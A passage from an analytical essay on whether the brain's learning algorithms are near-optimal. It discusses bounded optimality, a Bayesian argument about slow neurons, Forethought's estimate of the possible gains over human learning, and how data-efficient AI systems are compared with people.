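where E is the range of situations the machine may face, with their probabilities, and V is the average score that program l achieves in them. An old personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. Most of them cannot play chess at all, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules. It will lose to better programs on faster machines and still be bounded-optimal for that computer.

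Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. The machine can choose between procedures that differ in quality and speed. They prove that if the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. The table uses the numbers from one of their examples and adds an invented fourth procedure and a second machine that is ten times faster.

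| Procedure | Quality of the result | Time on the slow machine | Time on the fast machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 s | 0.2 s |
| B | 0.5 | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| C | 0.7 | 7 s | 0.7 s |
| D (invented) | 0.9 | 40 s | 4 s |

With a deadline of 5 seconds, the slow machine should run B and the fast one should run D. No better procedure than B can be found for the slow machine, but its result is still only 0.5, compared with 0.9 on the fast machine.

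The brain's distance from the best possible algorithm has two parts, the gap between its actual algorithm and the best algorithm for neurons, and the gap between the best algorithm for neurons and the best one for chips. If the brain learned half as efficiently as neurons allow, and chips allowed learning 100 times as efficient as neurons do, the total gap would be a factor of 200. Cannell's argument about evolution suggests that the first gap is small, and the argument about excluded algorithms suggests that the second is large, so they can both be right.

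They conflict only if Cannell's claim extends beyond neurons. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that the brain is efficient among all conventional computers, including chips that can share weights and run backpropagation. Natural selection among neural learning rules cannot support a claim that broad, because selection never acted on the alternatives.

A fair comparison of algorithms must also give both machines the same number of operations and the same experience. Otherwise a machine with a worse algorithm could win through speed alone. A program is bounded-optimal only for particular situations and a particular measure of success. Natural selection favored brains whose owners left more descendants, so a brain could be as good as neurons allow at finding food and raising children, and still be poorly designed for proving theorems.

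### How much slowness should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how strongly a fact should affect a belief. If p is the initial probability that the brain's algorithms are near-optimal for neurons, a is the chance of observing the fact if they are, and b is the chance of observing it if they are poor, the new probability is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

A fact matters only to the extent that a and b differ. The figures below are illustrative, and each row starts from a probability of 50 percent.

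| Fact and assumption | Chance if algorithms are near-optimal | Chance if algorithms are poor | New probability that they are near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow hardware, and cells had almost no route to faster parts | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Slow hardware, and cells had a good route to faster parts | 50% | 95% | 34% |
| Neurons well tuned to their energy supply | 80% | 50% | 62% |

If cells had almost no way to make faster parts, animals would have slow brains whether or not evolution was good at finding algorithms, so their slowness hardly changes the probability that it was. If a route to faster parts was available, a search good enough to find near-optimal algorithms would often have found that route too. Slow hardware would then be a sign that evolution searches badly, as Yudkowsky's argument assumes.

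Which case applies depends on whether a series of small changes, each useful in itself, could have led from ion channels to much faster parts. Cells can make better wires than axons. Cable bacteria, which live in mud, carry electrons over centimetres along protein fibres that conduct at least a thousand times better than the salty fluid in an axon. They use the fibres to get energy from chemicals in the mud, not to send signals, but perhaps some animal could have evolved such fibres in its nerves.

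A wire would have been of limited use without fast switches, however, because signals would still have to wait for ion channels and synapses, which take most of a millisecond or more. Engineers make transistors from extremely pure silicon, which they melt at over 1,400 degrees Celsius, and no organism makes anything similar. Cells also had little room to get faster with the parts they had, because thicker axons take up so much space that they can end up saving little time, and frequent spikes use a lot of energy. These facts favour the figure of 49 percent, though finding a plausible biological route to fast molecular switches would be a reason to move towards 34.

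The last row in the table applies the same rule to Cannell's argument. How far the argument raises the probability depends on whether evolution tunes learning rules as easily as it tunes channel numbers. Someone who thinks that neurons would be well tuned in either case should use the same figure for both, say 80 percent, which leaves the probability at 50 percent.

None of these results measures how likely it is that the brain's algorithms are close to the best that any machine could run. Even if they are the best for neurons, chips might be able to run much better ones.

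### Forethought's estimate of the room above human learning

In the Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. They start from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, then list ways learning could be more efficient and guess a range for the gain from each. A gain of 100 means that a system would become as capable as if it had trained with 100 times as much computation, not that a hundredth of the computation would be enough to train a system as capable as a person.

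| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More training data for a brain of this size | 10–100,000 times |
| Less time spent on irrelevant material | 3–10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 times |
| Going further in the directions in which people already differ | 3–10 times |
| Fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm | 3–30 times |
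| Better coordination between minds | 3–10 times |

The lower figures multiply to about 7,000 and the upper ones to about 90 trillion, or roughly 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of this range was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10 orders of magnitude.

The row on physical constraints covers the slow signals, the lack of weight sharing and the local learning rules. The row on fundamental improvements is based on the argument that evolution searches blindly and that the human genome, at no more than about a billion bits, can specify only a fairly simple learning algorithm. Programmers could write a far more complicated one, or build knowledge in directly. Together these two rows give a factor of 9 to 3,000. The three rows about data give a factor of 90 to 300 million, so most of the possible gain has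 little to do with slow neurons or bad algorithms.

The largest factor, for the amount of training data, comes from research on language models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the error of such models with the formula

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Their results suggest that training is most efficient with about 20 tokens per weight. Forethought counts the brain's 10^14 synapses as weights and gives it one data point per second for 30 years, or about 10^9. That is one data point for every 100,000 synapses.

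With these numbers, nearly all the avoidable error comes from having too little data. A network with 260 million weights and 8 billion tokens would reach the same error with about 1/47,000 of the computation. This reduction is close to the 4.5 orders of magnitude that the researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated for the paper.

There is good reason to distrust this result because, taken literally, the same calculation implies that a network with 260 million weights could match a human brain. No language model that small, trained on so little text, comes close to a person's abilities. The formula describes how well a certain type of network predicts text, and nobody has measured the equivalent curve for brains. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance between size and data may be completely different for the brain, but they still find it plausible that brains have too little data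 for their size, since no animal lives for thousands of years.

The total depends heavily on this factor. If the seven gains were independent and each were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total would have a 90 percent chance of lying between 6.6 and 11.2 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 8.9. Without the factor for training data, the midpoint would fall to 5.9. But the gains are probably not independent. An algorithm that used fast serial steps could count as either a fundamental improvement or freedom from a physical constraint, and a system that chose its own lessons would improve both the relevance and quality of its data.

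The paper itself gives reasons to doubt the estimate. It says the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and calls the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty. Most of the ranges have no calculation behind them. The largest historical gain it cites is a 100-fold reduction, over three years, in the computation needed to match the language model GPT-2, which is far less than even the low end of the estimate. The paper also mentions that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI doing AI research would produce a burst of more than tenfold improvement from better algorithms. They are discussing how far progress would get without more hardware, so they could be right even if the limit is very distant.

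Cannell's view implies a much smaller gap, at least for the rows about the brain's algorithm, but neither side has measured the gap. The table is most useful as a list of separate reasons why human learning might fall short. It also shows that someone can think highly of what evolution produced and still expect large gains from better data and fewer physical constraints.

### What AI systems show about efficiency

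By 2026, AI systems could solve problems in mathematics and programming that are too hard for almost everyone. They do this without spikes or local learning rules, so such abilities don't require the brain's way of learning. But a system can surpass people because it has a better algorithm or because it uses more computation and data, and we can't tell which from its results alone.

Artificial networks still need far more data. Cannell estimates that people think at the equivalent of about 10 tokens per second, or about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime. NVIDIA trained its 12-billion-weight model in 2025 on 10 trillion tokens, about 1,000 lifetimes' worth. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so this model needed about 7 × 10^23 operations, close to the estimate for a human lifetime. Despite using a similar amount of computation, the model is far worse than people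 at many tasks, though it can answer questions about more subjects than any one person.

Leading models use much more computation than that, though companies rarely publish the full figures. Forethought assumes that the first AI able to do all the work of AI researchers will take about 10^28 operations to train, 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime. On that assumption, the AI would match a person's ability despite learning less efficiently. The comparison is also complicated because a person inherits a brain shaped by evolution, while a language model learns from text in which people have already written down their discoveries.

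In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues trained a program called EfficientZero on a narrower task, playing Atari video games, with two hours of play per game. In the median game it scored higher than human testers who had practised for about as long. Unlike the testers, the program had no earlier experience of the world, but it simulated many possible moves for each one it made. It therefore learned as much as people did from each hour of play, but probably not from each step of computation.
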